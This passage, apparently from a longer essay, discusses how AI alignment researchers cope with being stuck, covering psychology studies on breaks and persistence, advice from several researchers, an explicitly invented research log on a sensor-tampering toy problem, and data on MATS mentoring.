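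Indecision can do harm too. Veronika Brandstätter and colleagues use the term *action crisis* for being torn between pursuing a goal and giving it up after repeated setbacks. In studies they published in 2013, marathon runners who were more torn about their goal released more of the stress hormone cortisol and did worse in a race two weeks later. But the doubts may not have caused the poor results, since training that goes badly can make a runner both doubt the goal and run slowly.

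In 2003, Carsten Wrosch and colleagues reported three studies of how easily people give up goals they can't reach and how easily they take up new ones. The participants were 115 undergraduates, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. Both abilities could go with higher wellbeing, and how strongly one was linked to wellbeing depended on the other. These are correlations between self-reports, and happier people may simply find it easier to move on.

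The findings point in different directions partly because the psychologists measured different things. Lucas and Nordgren counted ideas in a task where there were more ideas to find, while Wrosch and colleagues measured wellbeing and asked about goals that were already out of reach. Erin doesn't know whether a solution to the two-camera problem is out of reach, and knowing would mostly settle her decision. Stopping might also make her happier while leaving the field worse off, or the reverse.

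The work on action crises suggests that a stopping rule can also help in a way unrelated to probabilities, by limiting how often a researcher reconsiders quitting. If Erin asks herself every morning whether to quit, she may spend the year torn between the two options, whereas setting 1 April as the date to decide can leave her free to work in February. This is an inference from studies of athletes and students, and it may not hold for someone who starts worrying about the April decision in January.

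### Leaving without relabelling the work

A stopping rule is easier to follow if the researcher has somewhere else to go. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, expects people working on the hardest alignment problems to have less funding, mentorship and company than their colleagues. He advises them to keep lines of retreat open as far as they can and not to commit themselves to sacrifice. He has seen people grit their teeth and make sacrifices when they could have been happier and more productive without them. One way to offset these disadvantages is to do some side work that others can easily recognise as valuable.

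For Erin this could mean keeping up her programming, publishing the odd experiment with a colleague and not spending all her savings. If she stops, she could follow tsvibt's advice to say so openly and not relabel an easier job as work on the hard problem. He thinks relabelling is unhealthy, and it also misleads others about how many people are working on each problem. A funder who counts five relabelled projects may conclude that the hard problem has enough people.

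A line of retreat may make retreating more likely. Side projects bring quick results and praise, so a researcher may drift towards them in the same way that funders' preferences push out people like Wentworth's Alice. A researcher who always has a side project may also never put in the uninterrupted years that tsvibt himself thinks the problem needs. But somebody with no alternative has a strong motive to keep believing in a failing approach. Limiting side projects to a fixed share of the week would reduce the drift, though they would still be as tempting.

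People disagree about which problem is the hard one, which also weakens the charge of relabelling. A theorist who moves to experiments on current models may sincerely believe they are the better route. She has relabelled her work only if she still thinks the old problem is the one that matters and says otherwise. As with flinching, other people can't easily check this. tsvibt also says he doesn't know how well his own mentoring has worked.

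When an organization stops a line of research, being open about its reasons can have side effects. One critic of MIRI's change of strategy predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would succeed mainly in discouraging technical research. The risk is real because a newcomer may hear "we stopped because time is short" as "nobody can do this." But if MIRI had lost hope and kept quiet about it, donors and recruits would have kept making decisions based on a belief its leaders no longer held.

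### When stress is the reason for doing the research

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum is blunter with people rushing to become alignment researchers within months. If they are cramming because of stress, the writer says, they should stop and find a less direct way to help, such as taking practical burdens off researchers or doing good work in a field they already love. The writer argues that people are responsible for results rather than effort, so someone who would achieve more elsewhere isn't shirking by going there. The writer admits that this view could be gravely mistaken.

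The advice makes good sense for a frightened student who reads about alignment until two in the morning and has never enjoyed a proof. It fits Dan less well. He has training, a problem he considers important and perhaps some talent for it. His trouble is that he spends his evenings refreshing the news, a habit he could continue if he left research for an office job at the same institute.

Stress can also be a poor guide to who is good at the work. Given the high neuroticism in AE Studio's survey, the field might lose many of its members, including some of its best, if everyone who felt anxious about AI left direct research. It would be more useful for Dan to ask whether he would still choose the camera problem in a calm week. If he would, he needs help with the anxiety more than he needs a new career.

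Another objection came from a reader who thought that alignment research was no longer the bottleneck, and that the people who matter most now are those who can get AI companies to halt or governments to make them. For someone who accepts this, leaving research to campaign needn't mean leaving the most important work. Campaigning may even be more stressful than research, since campaigners also go through long periods without results.

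## What researchers do while they are stuck

Several alignment researchers have described what they do when they are stuck, and most of their advice rests on their own experience. Nobody seems to have compared researchers who follow it with researchers who don't. Experiments support only two of the practices below, taking breaks and going easy on oneself after a failure, and those experiments tested people other than alignment researchers on short tasks.

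### Changing the activity

Xu's research loop has four steps, and he would start to worry after about three days on one step without the others. Working on each step helps correct mistakes in the others. For example, someone who spends two weeks deciding what an algorithm should do without writing one down won't find out that the goal was vague.

If Dan has been drawing toy cases since Monday, he should propose an algorithm on Thursday, even a crude one. Xu calls crude attempts on the full problem "potshots" and thinks they are worth making because people often don't know how hard a problem is. The problem may turn out to be easy, and if it doesn't, the way the potshot fails shows where the difficulty lies.

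Xu also describes one situation in two ways and checks that the answer stays the same. For instance, "a AND b" means the same as "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)", so a rule that gives different answers for them depends on the notation.

Xu's three-day limit is an impression of one kind of work. A theorist who has to learn a new branch of mathematics will often exceed it and needn't worry.

Turner's routine is more general. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he describes it roughly like this:

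1. Notice being stuck.
2. Go down a list of tactics.
3. Write down which one worked.
4. Give that tactic more weight next time.

He doesn't give the list, which would differ from person to person. It could include two of his other habits, asking for a concrete example and separating observations from inferences. "I have no result since April" is an observation, while "I can't do this" is an inference, and Dan could easily write both in his notebook as if they were the same kind of thing.

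Turner wrote in 2022 that he does not stay stuck. He later got stuck on shard theory and burned out, so the routine he designed does not always work, even for him.

Some people may be less stuck than they feel. Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, mostly in interpretability, divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up in *How I think about my research process* (2025). He thinks junior researchers often get stuck early because they believe they are already testing hypotheses when they are still exploring. They feel bad about having no clear next step, although hardly anybody has one while exploring.

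His remedy is to keep a stock of standard experiments, run many of them without looking for the best one, and ask often whether they are yielding enough information for the time they take. If they have yielded nothing new lately, he advises trying something different. He also suggests setting a five-minute timer and listing everything one could do next.

This advice works well when an experiment takes an hour. Nanda wrote it for empirical work with quick feedback and only hopes that it applies more widely. A theorist can spend a morning on a thought experiment and learn nothing, and has no standard plots to turn to. Xu's questions about toy cases are probably the closest equivalent.

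### Choosing the next calculation

Before starting a calculation, Xu asks what he hopes to learn from it. In his experience, unguided exploration is rarely useful, and the question helps him drop work that is fun but unproductive. Nanda instead tells people who are exploring to follow their curiosity, and says exploration should eventually feel like play.

The disagreement is mostly about how long the work takes. An interpretability researcher can plot some data in less time than it takes to justify the plot. If a calculation will take Dan a week, it is worth spending ten minutes first on what it could show him.

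When a research direction would take a lot of work, Nanda asks how to find out as quickly as possible whether it is doomed. For the two cameras, that means testing every new idea against the single hack first. Starting with the separate hacks is tempting because the idea will probably work there, and early success is pleasant.

Xu also wants toy cases to be exact. Nobody can calculate with "pictures of animals, some of which are dogs", so he would rather have strings of 1,000 bits, generated by a stated rule, and call a string a dog if its first 50 bits are all 1. Researchers can then check whether a proposed algorithm finds the dogs.

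When several next steps look possible, Xu prefers to explore each a little before going far with any. Ideas from one direction often help with another, and this avoids spending months on a dead end while a better path goes unexplored. Nanda warns that people who constantly switch directions learn nothing. He says some researchers need to hear that they should move on and others that they should stop waiting for the perfect opportunity, and most people know which advice applies to them.

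Xu also advises against switching directions just because a search for a counterexample has become tedious. He quotes the mathematician Paul Halmos on John von Neumann, who would meet a horrible infinite series during such a search, recognise it as a theta function and keep going where others would start again. Dropping a direction because the algebra has turned ugly is closer to flinching than to breadth-first search, in which people switch because another direction looks better. Persisting is easier now that an AI agent can do much of the ugly algebra, provided someone can tell it exactly what to calculate.

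### Breaking whole designs

tsvibt recommends an exercise in which people invent designs for safe AI and then destroy them. A newcomer would:

1. Take about five complete designs for useful, safe AI and work out why each can't succeed.
2. Do something else for a while.
3. Invent one or two designs, and break those along with a few more from the literature.
4. After each failure, state a lesson much broader than the failure supports, then argue against it.

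tsvibt says people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and ranks this among the few most important pieces of advice in the post.

The designs should be complete because otherwise people won't learn to spot shell games, in which each part of a design leaves the difficulty to another part. Suppose a reporter will be honest if people label the training scenes correctly. People will label them correctly if AI assistants explain the scenes honestly. And the assistants will be honest if somebody has solved the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Three teams could work on the three parts for years, each assuming that another team is working on the hard one.

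The last step is meant to make people form hypotheses. Someone who has studied a chess-playing AI may realize that it is too simple to reveal much about minds. The broader lesson would be that nothing unlike a mind will reveal much about minds, which would rule out a great deal of other work. tsvibt grants that such a sweeping claim is much more likely to be false, so the exercise includes a counterargument. People who skip it can harm themselves. The specialists Gao remembers were also drawing a broad lesson when they dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching.

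Turner does something similar with everyday mistakes. When he cuts his hand with a knife or misses a deadline, he asks what more general error he is making.

The evidence for the exercise is tsvibt's own experience. The exercise is probably better as training than as a way out of a stuck period. A newcomer who breaks ten published designs will mostly rediscover known counterexamples, which don't count as progress, but doing so may save them from spending a year on another flawed design.

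### Understanding with nothing to show for it

Xu expects researchers to have a new example or algorithm to show within days or weeks, and tells them not to settle for a feeling of understanding without anything concrete behind it. He would do a lot, though not anything, to avoid work that seems philosophical. tsvibt tells people to dwell in the fundamental questions "for however long it takes", and expects those who discuss only nice mathematical and empirical things to end up searching hopelessly where it is easy to look rather than where the answers are likely to be.

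Each rule suits a different sort of problem. Xu's applies when the researcher can say what kind of object would be an answer, such as an algorithm, a counterexample or a proof. The two-camera problem qualifies, because anyone can check a proposed rule against the table. tsvibt's is meant for questions like what values are or what a concept is, where nobody can say what kind of object would be an answer. Demanding a result by Friday on these questions will mostly push people to a different one.

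Soares felt less confused every week on a MIRI programme that largely failed, which is a reason to be careful with the second rule. However, along with long musing, tsvibt recommends alternating between producing ideas and criticizing them, and watching for a secret hope that an idea is good because it would bring collaborators or funding.

Turner tests his understanding by trying to give an example, which works even for very abstract questions. He once wrote a sentence about how parts of a mind might bargain with each other, couldn't give an example, and concluded that he didn't really know what he was talking about. Xu asks for much more than an example, but someone who has thought about values for a month should be able to give one that they couldn't have given before.

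Many problems need both rules. In the camera problem, Xu's suits the mathematical part and tsvibt's suits the conceptual part. It would help Dan to decide on Monday which part he is working on. Otherwise he can fail to get a mathematical result, tell himself he was working on the concepts, and never notice that he has changed the standard he judges his work by.

tsvibt has also suggested a cheaper way to try the slow kind of work. A person takes some ordinary job, spends five hours a week thinking about alignment completely from scratch, writes about it, and does more if it starts to go somewhere. About ten people have heard this suggestion from tsvibt, who doesn't know if it has worked for any of them. The guess is that most people in that position end up adopting their employer's opinions.

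### One problem or several

Somebody once asked staff at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose staff mostly work outside technical alignment, how they stay motivated when a problem yields nothing tangible for a week. One said they talk to lots of people about the problem. Another couldn't remember such a week, because they count finding that several options are useless as progress if it means they try something else next time.

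One answer about motivation recommends keeping several projects going and switching between them halfway through the day, or whenever boredom sets in. The second project gives a researcher something to finish while the first is stalled. But tsvibt reports being able to really investigate only one thing for months or years, and only with extra effort, and estimates normal capacity at about 0.7 of a serious inquiry. By that estimate, a researcher who takes on a second hard problem can't give either one enough attention.

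Both can be right if the second project is light. Dan could review code in the afternoons and still think about the cameras, but a second open problem in alignment theory would probably take up the attention he needs for the first. Rethink Priorities staff also tend to work on projects that end within months, so their experience is a poor guide to a problem that lasts for years.

One researcher describes a problem that fits Dan better. A researcher can spend so much time asking whether this is the right project that they never finish it, just as a computer can use so much of its power reordering its tasks that it never completes any. The remedy is to commit to the project for a fixed period and think about priorities afterwards. Another researcher plans each day the evening before, so that their mood the next morning has less effect on what they do.

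### What a break does

Psychologists call setting a problem aside and coming back to it *incubation*. In the usual experiment, one group works on a problem, does something else for a while and returns to it, while another group works without a break for the same total time. Sio and Ormerod pooled 117 such studies in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009) and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations, according to Gilhooly's *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (2016). A person who took a break would therefore do better than one who didn't about 58% of the time. In *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (2024), Liu, Li and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect of 0.393 standard deviations across 52 studies of creative tasks, which corresponds to about 61%.

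In these comparisons, working time is equal and the break is extra. They show that people get more out of an hour's work if they interrupt it with a break, but not that taking the break is better than working for those extra minutes. Nanda goes further, claiming from experience that breaks typically add to a person's productive time.

Breaks helped more with tasks that have many possible answers, such as thinking of uses for a brick, than with riddles that have a single solution. They also helped more when people had worked longer beforehand, and less when people filled the break with something demanding. With word puzzles, doing an easy task during the break helped more than resting. If this carries over to research, Dan should put in a solid morning's work and then spend his break on the washing-up rather than the difficult paper.

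One explanation for why breaks help is that they let people forget a wrong approach. In an experiment that Gilhooly describes, people who were stuck on a geometry puzzle read newspapers or did a crossword for four or twelve minutes. The break helped, but neither its length nor the activity made a difference. In another experiment, people who had received misleading hints were more likely to solve a word problem once they had forgotten the hints.

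Gilhooly thinks unconscious work also plays a part, because a break can help even when it comes right after people get the instructions, before they have a wrong approach to forget. The famous anecdotes are poor evidence for this. The story of Kekulé discovering the structure of benzene in a dream is false, and Poincaré described his own sudden insights almost 30 years after he had them.

More recent results are mixed. In *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025) had 85 people list unusual uses for objects twice, with about 15 minutes of a simple matching task in between. They listed more uses the second time, but everyone had taken the break, so the improvement may have come from having a second try. How much their minds wandered during the break made no difference on this task. Du and colleagues also cite two recent studies in which a break like this did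 not help.

These breaks last minutes, and Dan has been stuck since the spring. He has already had about two hundred nights and thirty weekends away from the cameras, so one more free afternoon probably won't be enough. If the forgetting explanation is right, he may be stuck because he never sets the old approach aside for long enough to forget it. A few weeks on something quite different might help more, though nobody seems to have tested breaks that long on people with research problems.

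### After a bad week

Nanda describes good research habits as ideals. He falls short of them himself, and he asks readers not to beat themselves up when they do too. Everybody wastes time, and he thinks it helps to look back at a week and ask what could go faster, but not to feel guilty about it. He also tells researchers that their standards are probably too high.

When Turner's thoughts become unreasonably dark, he takes it as a sign that his thinking is impaired. He asks himself whether he has eaten and drunk enough that day, and whether he should call a friend. Most people would argue with the thought first. But a researcher who decides at eleven at night, without having had dinner, that the whole field is hopeless loses nothing by reconsidering after breakfast. The check is meant for a bad evening, and someone whose dark thoughts continue through weeks of proper meals and company needs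 a doctor.

*Self-compassion*, which means treating one's own failures with the understanding one would show a friend, can make people work harder, though some worry that it will make them lazy. The psychologists Juliana Breines and Serena Chen tested this in four experiments published in 2012. In one, the experimenters encouraged some people who had done badly on a difficult test to be self-compassionate. These people then studied longer for a second test than those who received a boost to their self-esteem or no message.

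This is some evidence against the worry, though it comes from a single session with a test that people could study for. As with the hopeful Waldo searchers, extra time helps only if it is spent on something that can succeed. Self-reproach also seems unlikely to add much for a stuck researcher, who is already trying and lacks an idea.

### An invented month

Most of this advice is easier to follow with a log of when a step began, which tactics worked and what a calculation was supposed to show. Nanda's weekly review includes questions about what progress the researcher has made, what got in the way and what is still confusing.

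The log below is invented. It covers November 2026 and belongs to Dan.

One hack, *h*, controls both cameras. The question for the month is whether anything inside the AI's model, apart from the names, distinguishes *h* from the diamond, *d*.

*2–6 November.* I tried an order rule, under which the hack is the variable that joins the formula last. Let *o* mean that something blocks the lens. For x = (d AND NOT o) OR h, the rule correctly gives *h*. On Wednesday I rewrote the formula as x = (d OR h) AND (NOT o OR h). This gives the same picture in all eight cases, but no single variable joins last, so the rule can't identify the hack. I'm ruling it out unless measurements on real networks show that training reliably produces the first form.

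*9–13 November.* I made no progress this week. I drew toy cases from Monday to Wednesday but proposed nothing. After three days on one step, I switched to trying to break two published designs. Both need somebody to know which training scenes contain a hack. I felt clever until Friday, when I found both objections in the 2021 report on the diamond. I also planned a big simulation, but cancelled it because I couldn't say what it would teach me.

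*16–20 November.* I tried using time to tell the hack from the diamond. The vault is sealed, so the diamond can disappear but can't come back, whereas a hack can begin at any time. The hack is therefore whichever variable can switch from off to on. This handles a single hack on both cameras, the first such case I've handled since the spring. On Thursday I found a counterexample in which the hacker got in before the sealing and the hack can only end. In that case *h* and *d* can both switch off but never on, so I can swap them again. The rule fails as a general solution, but it works if the hack begins after the sealing.

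*23–27 November.* The Axios story came out on Tuesday. I read replies until one in the morning, read more on Wednesday, and lost both days. On Wednesday night I decided that none of this matters, then noticed I had eaten only crisps. I ate, rang my sister, and slept. On Thursday I left my phone in a drawer and wrote up the sealed vault in two pages. While writing, I saw that the rule also assumes the AI uses one variable for the diamond all day, not a new one every hour. I haven't tested that.

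In December I plan to look for a fact about how diamonds change over time that the early hacker can't imitate. I'll stop on 18 December if I have no candidate, or sooner if I can prove that a hack could obey any such rule, since looking at change over time would then be no help. If someone shows that networks do learn the first form of the formula, I'll go back to the order rule.

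## How mentors and training programmes help

Dan spent two days in November finding flaws in published designs before he found that both of his objections were already in the 2021 report on the diamond. Someone who knew that report well could have told him so on the first morning, but his log for that month has no entry about showing his work to anyone.

Many junior researchers lose time this way, according to seven current or former mentors at MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. For a post published in 2023, a MATS contractor asked them which participants had been most promising, what had made those participants stand out and what the others lacked. The mentors mostly described people who took part in the summer and autumn of 2022.

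The mentors said that many participants became discouraged if they didn't find a promising research direction quickly, or if the first one or two led nowhere. The best participants stayed curious and energetic without a clear direction. When they got stuck, they read around the problem, emailed people, and asked their peers for help. The mentors also valued a detailed understanding of AI risk, skill with language models, and the ability to explain a problem briefly in a meeting.

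In interviews, mentors often named social skills, mental health and motivation among their first three answers. The interviewer, a former doctoral student in clinical psychology, was surprised and wondered whether the questions had been leading, but mentors gave these answers even when the questions were very open. Junior researchers tended to worry instead about not being clever enough or not having a PhD. The interviewer suggested training people in what to do when stuck, when to ask for help and how to stay motivated when lost. One reader, who wasn't doing a PhD, replied that these are among the main things people learn during a PhD in AI.

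Seven interviews can show what some mentors notice, but not what makes research succeed. The mentors already knew how each project had gone, and it is easier to seem energetic when an idea is working. MATS also selects hard for technical ability; in winter 2023–24, it accepted 15% of 429 applicants. People who have passed the same technical filter will differ more in other ways, so motivation may look more important among them than it is among researchers in general.

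### How MATS divides the work

In 2026, someone who had worked as a research manager in MATS's London office described how the programme splits support between mentors and research managers. By default, a participant meets their mentor for 30 minutes a week to discuss only the research done so far and the tasks for the coming week. The research manager helps with everything else, including keeping to goals, settling conflicts, planning a career, making good use of mentor meetings and, often, sleep.

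Some mentors give much more time than the default. Participants in winter 2023–24 reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them.

MATS used to offer this kind of help mainly to people who asked for it. In autumn 2023 it tried compulsory weekly check-ins with the participants mentored by Ethan Perez. A staff member asked each of them how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing they needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez found the summaries so useful that MATS made these check-ins its main form of support.

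A compulsory meeting should suit people who are stuck, since they may be too embarrassed to ask for one. Another reason, according to MATS, is that mentors help decide who can continue in the programme and may also advise grantmakers. A participant who tells their mentor "I've had no ideas since January" could damage their own prospects.

The research manager only partly solves this problem, because the manager reports to the mentor. MATS planned to pass information on with the participant's consent, but one mentor valued the updates as a way to learn things the participant hadn't told them directly. A participant who knows this might not open up to either of them. MATS also has a community manager for conflicts and emotional support, and tries to keep that help separate from evaluation where appropriate.

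The research manager may also be unable to judge the research. The London manager admits they don't enjoy research, and 40% of the mentors who worked with a research manager in winter 2023–24 suggested that more research experience would help. A manager like this could notice that Dan sleeps badly after reading the news, but probably couldn't tell him whether the sealed vault was worth another month.

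### What participants' ratings can show

MATS asked participants and mentors to estimate what research management had done for them over the ten weeks:

| | Participants | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it, out of 10 (average) | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Extra work accomplished (median) | 10% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours in ten weeks (median) | 10 | 4 |
| Grant they would have accepted instead (median) | $1,000 | $3,000 |

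These are people's guesses about what they would have done without the support. The participants' guesses are also hard to reconcile with each other. Ten hours is 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks, so a 10% gain would have to come mostly from using the same hours better, unless participants counted only about 100 of their 400 hours as productive.

One participant wrote that talking to their research manager "helped me avoid getting more burned-out". Another realized during these conversations that they were almost constantly short of sleep. A third, an experienced researcher working alone, got little from the meetings.

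None of this shows whether the support helps people through a stuck period. MATS had no comparison group that went without it, and the programme lasted only ten weeks. Averages can also hide the people who are stuck. If ten of 56 participants were badly stuck and rated the support 5 out of 10, while everyone else gave it 8.5, the average would still be 7.9. The benefits can also be uneven. The median participant gained no productive hours from the community manager's support, but the group as a whole gained 170.

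More recent ratings are higher but less specific. Ryan Kidd of MATS reports that participants gave a later programme 9.4 out of 10 on average. They were rating the whole experience, and a person can enjoy the company and the office while making no progress on their research problem.

More direct evidence comes from MATS's survey of its four-month extension, in which 36 people continued their projects from April 2024 with more independence and less contact with their mentors. MATS found that some had trouble with motivation and productivity, and some felt isolated. Research management helped more than it had in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved. Participants' advice to their successors included planning for an absent mentor and not isolating themselves to be productive. Only 16 people answered the survey at the end and 18 took part in a follow-up about five months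 later, so those who struggled most may be missing from the results.

In the follow-up, three of the 18 had no job after the support stopped. Others lacked collaborators, funding or a research direction, and MATS says this typically left them feeling stuck.

### Firm but abstract advice

tsvibt has some advice for people who mentor others on the hardest alignment problems. If a student is very motivated, he suggests guidance that is firm but as abstract as possible. His model is a climbing coach who doesn't tell the climber where to put a foot, but tells them to try more methods and more varied ones. This nudges the student while leaving them free to find new ways of thinking.

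He also warns that students learn the habit a piece of advice encourages. If a mentor tells Dan to trust a particular researcher about what values are, Dan mainly learns to let somebody else answer that question.

The advice makes sense for problems that nobody has solved. If the mentor knew the next step, the problem would be much easier, and a mentor who names one anyway will probably take it from an approach that has already failed. "Look for something the formula leaves out" could lead Dan to time, shadows or the power supply. "Look at time" would have got him to the sealed vault months earlier, but he might never have thought about shadows or the power supply.

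Now suppose the student is Erin in November, when she dreads the whiteboard. She has been trying to vary her methods since April, so if her mentor tells her to do that, she may hear it as a complaint that she hasn't tried hard enough. More than freedom, she needs a task she can finish and know she has finished. Her mentor could ask her to work out by Thursday whether a hacker who got in early could also fake the diamond's shadow, and to bring whatever she has.

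The experiment by Endres and colleagues with management students gives this some indirect support. But the mentor is now choosing the direction, so after two or three such tasks they should probably ask Erin to set the next one herself.

tsvibt limits his advice to motivated students, so Erin isn't a counterexample to it. But the same person can be motivated in April and demoralised in November, and a mentor who doesn't notice the change will keep giving advice that has stopped working. tsvibt also tells his readers that they may not be cut out for this research and that this is fine. It's a kind thing to write in a general guide. From Erin's own mentor, in her worst month, it would sound like a verdict, and one bad month is poor evidence for it.

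### What other supervisors do

In March 2026, *Nature* published a letter from the head of a new laboratory who wanted to teach doctoral students perseverance without "swooping in" to solve their problems. In *A PhD student is stuck. How do I teach perseverance?*, Boeck (2026) asked four experienced supervisors how to do this.

Marie-Emilie Terret, a cell biologist, adjusts her help to the student. She gave one confident student some guidance and let them work out solutions alone. Another student did her first few experiments with Terret beside her. Adjusting this way seems better than always giving abstract guidance or always giving concrete guidance, and it fits the difference between Erin in April and Erin in November. Terret also helps students determine whether an experiment failed because of a technical error or its design, which gives them something to do about the failure.

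The biochemist Sloan Devlin tells stuck students to talk to people who know more, keep reading, and keep trying new approaches. One of her students needed to test whether a bacterium could remove a chemical group from a steroid. The student found a study more than 40 years old in which growing the bacterium alongside another strain increased this activity, and the method worked for the student too.

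Reading can show a stuck alignment theorist which ideas have failed, as it did for Dan, though an old paper is unlikely to contain the answer. Alignment mentors disagree about how much reading to recommend. Some of the seven mentors MATS's contractor interviewed thought people undervalue reading, and one had read everything on Christiano's blog. tsvibt suggests a few texts and advises against reading much more.

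Carlos Menck, a molecular biologist, offers struggling students simpler projects, which he calls "rice and beans". One of his students failed to block a gene with one technique, tried others, and developed the laboratory's first successful virus for carrying genes into cells. The student finished his thesis and is now a professor. Menck can count this as a success because a doctoral student needs a thesis. In alignment, a simpler project can help a struggling student without addressing the important problem, unless the mentor makes sure that the project includes what makes the problem hard.

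The four supervisors work in biology and biomedical engineering, and Boeck reports their experience without testing it. People who give advice in a careers column also tend to choose examples that ended well.

Neel Nanda, who supervises MATS participants, expects a mentor to be much more directive. In his view a good mentor:

- suggests problems to beginners, because choosing one is among the slowest skills to learn
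- helps them decide which experiments to run
- points them to earlier work
- looks for mistakes in their results
- presses them to change direction when a project isn't working.

He considers the last of these one of the most valuable things he does at MATS. A weekly check-in also made more difference than he expected. Many people work better when they have to show somebody what they have done, although he notes that this can also increase stress. He advises beginners to look for a mentor who has time for them, not simply the most famous one.

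Nanda recommends learning to imitate a mentor's judgement. Before each meeting, the student writes down questions and predicts the mentor's answers, then asks about any answers that differ from the predictions. tsvibt would worry about this, since he wants people to defer as little as possible on the questions that determine what they work on.

Whether imitating a mentor is a good idea depends mostly on how good the mentor's judgement is and how well anyone can check it. Nanda works in interpretability, where an experiment can show within days that a mentor's hunch was wrong. A mentor who has tested many such hunches has judgement worth copying. No mentor has that kind of record on what the camera problem leaves out about real AI systems, so Dan could learn to predict his mentor perfectly and end up making the same mistakes. He could still safely copy how the mentor checks a proof or searches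 for a counterexample, because he can see whether those methods work.

### Ten weeks to show something

MATS scheduled its latest fellowship for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. In the winter of 2023–24, participants had to submit a research plan halfway through and give a ten-minute talk at the end. When that programme finished, more than 60% saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, a smaller proportion than at the start. MATS suggested that the proportion fell because people had concentrated on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing work they couldn't publish. Concentrating on publishable projects is good for their careers, but it discourages them from choosing a problem like the two cameras.

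Under the invented rates from the section on stopping, a programme that judged people on results after ten weeks would turn away most of those who had chosen a sound approach. If a sound approach shows a visible result in half of all quarters, about 59% of the people using one would have nothing to show by then. If it does so in 15% of quarters, the figure rises to about 88%.

MATS has two ways to soften this. The halfway assessment is of a plan, which a stuck person can write, and participants can now apply to continue for another six or twelve months. In 2024, admission to the extension depended on the mentor's endorsement, the research plan and outside funding, and 36 of 50 applicants got in. But a mentor may find it hard to endorse someone who has produced nothing, and outside funders may be no more patient. Ten weeks can be too short even for ordinary projects, since many participants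 in the 2024 extension said the extension was often the only stage in which they produced work that others could assess.

Nanda also advises beginners who have learned the basics to work in sprints of one or two weeks, changing projects after each sprint unless the current one is going very well. This is a sensible way to learn interpretability quickly, which is his aim, but it would be a bad rule for a problem as slow as Byrnes's.

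### Five weeks on the hard part

Kabir Kumar tried to build a programme for working directly on the hard problems. *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks* invited people to look for ways to make an AI do what people want, with strong evidence that these would still work for superintelligence. Participants would work in teams, ideally of three to five, for at least ten hours a week from 2 August to 6 September 2025. The mentors included Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI's Agent Foundations team.

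In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, Kumar describes a programme that nearly 300 people signed up for, about half of them with PhDs. It started two weeks late, and about 15 people took part. Kumar blames mostly fixable mistakes for its failure. The first 300 applicants had been promised personal feedback, but Kumar was the only person on the team with the time, interest and knowledge to write it. A colleague's custom software for reviewing applications needed several days of repairs, and reviewing them by hand proved faster. Kumar also wasted some of the mentors' time, because the plans for them were vague and people didn't join their research.

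The research guides caused a further delay. Kumar had expected a broad overview of each topic to be manageable, but writing one took a lot of reading and mathematics, even for more technical members of the team. This slightly supports tsvibt's claim that newcomers can't simply look up the hard problems, though a team with more time might have managed it.

Next time Kumar plans to allow at least three months for preparation, promise feedback to only 50 applicants, start with a simple reading list and ask experienced researchers for help earlier. One reader thought feedback for rejected applicants should have waited until after the programme, since it wasn't what made the programme valuable. Another welcomed the public account of a failure because it might make others less afraid to try.

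Kumar doesn't report what the 15 participants produced, and the organisation failed before the idea got a fair test. Even if the programme had run smoothly, 15 people working the minimum hours would have put in 750 hours in total. That is about 19 weeks of full-time work for one person, far less than Byrnes needed.
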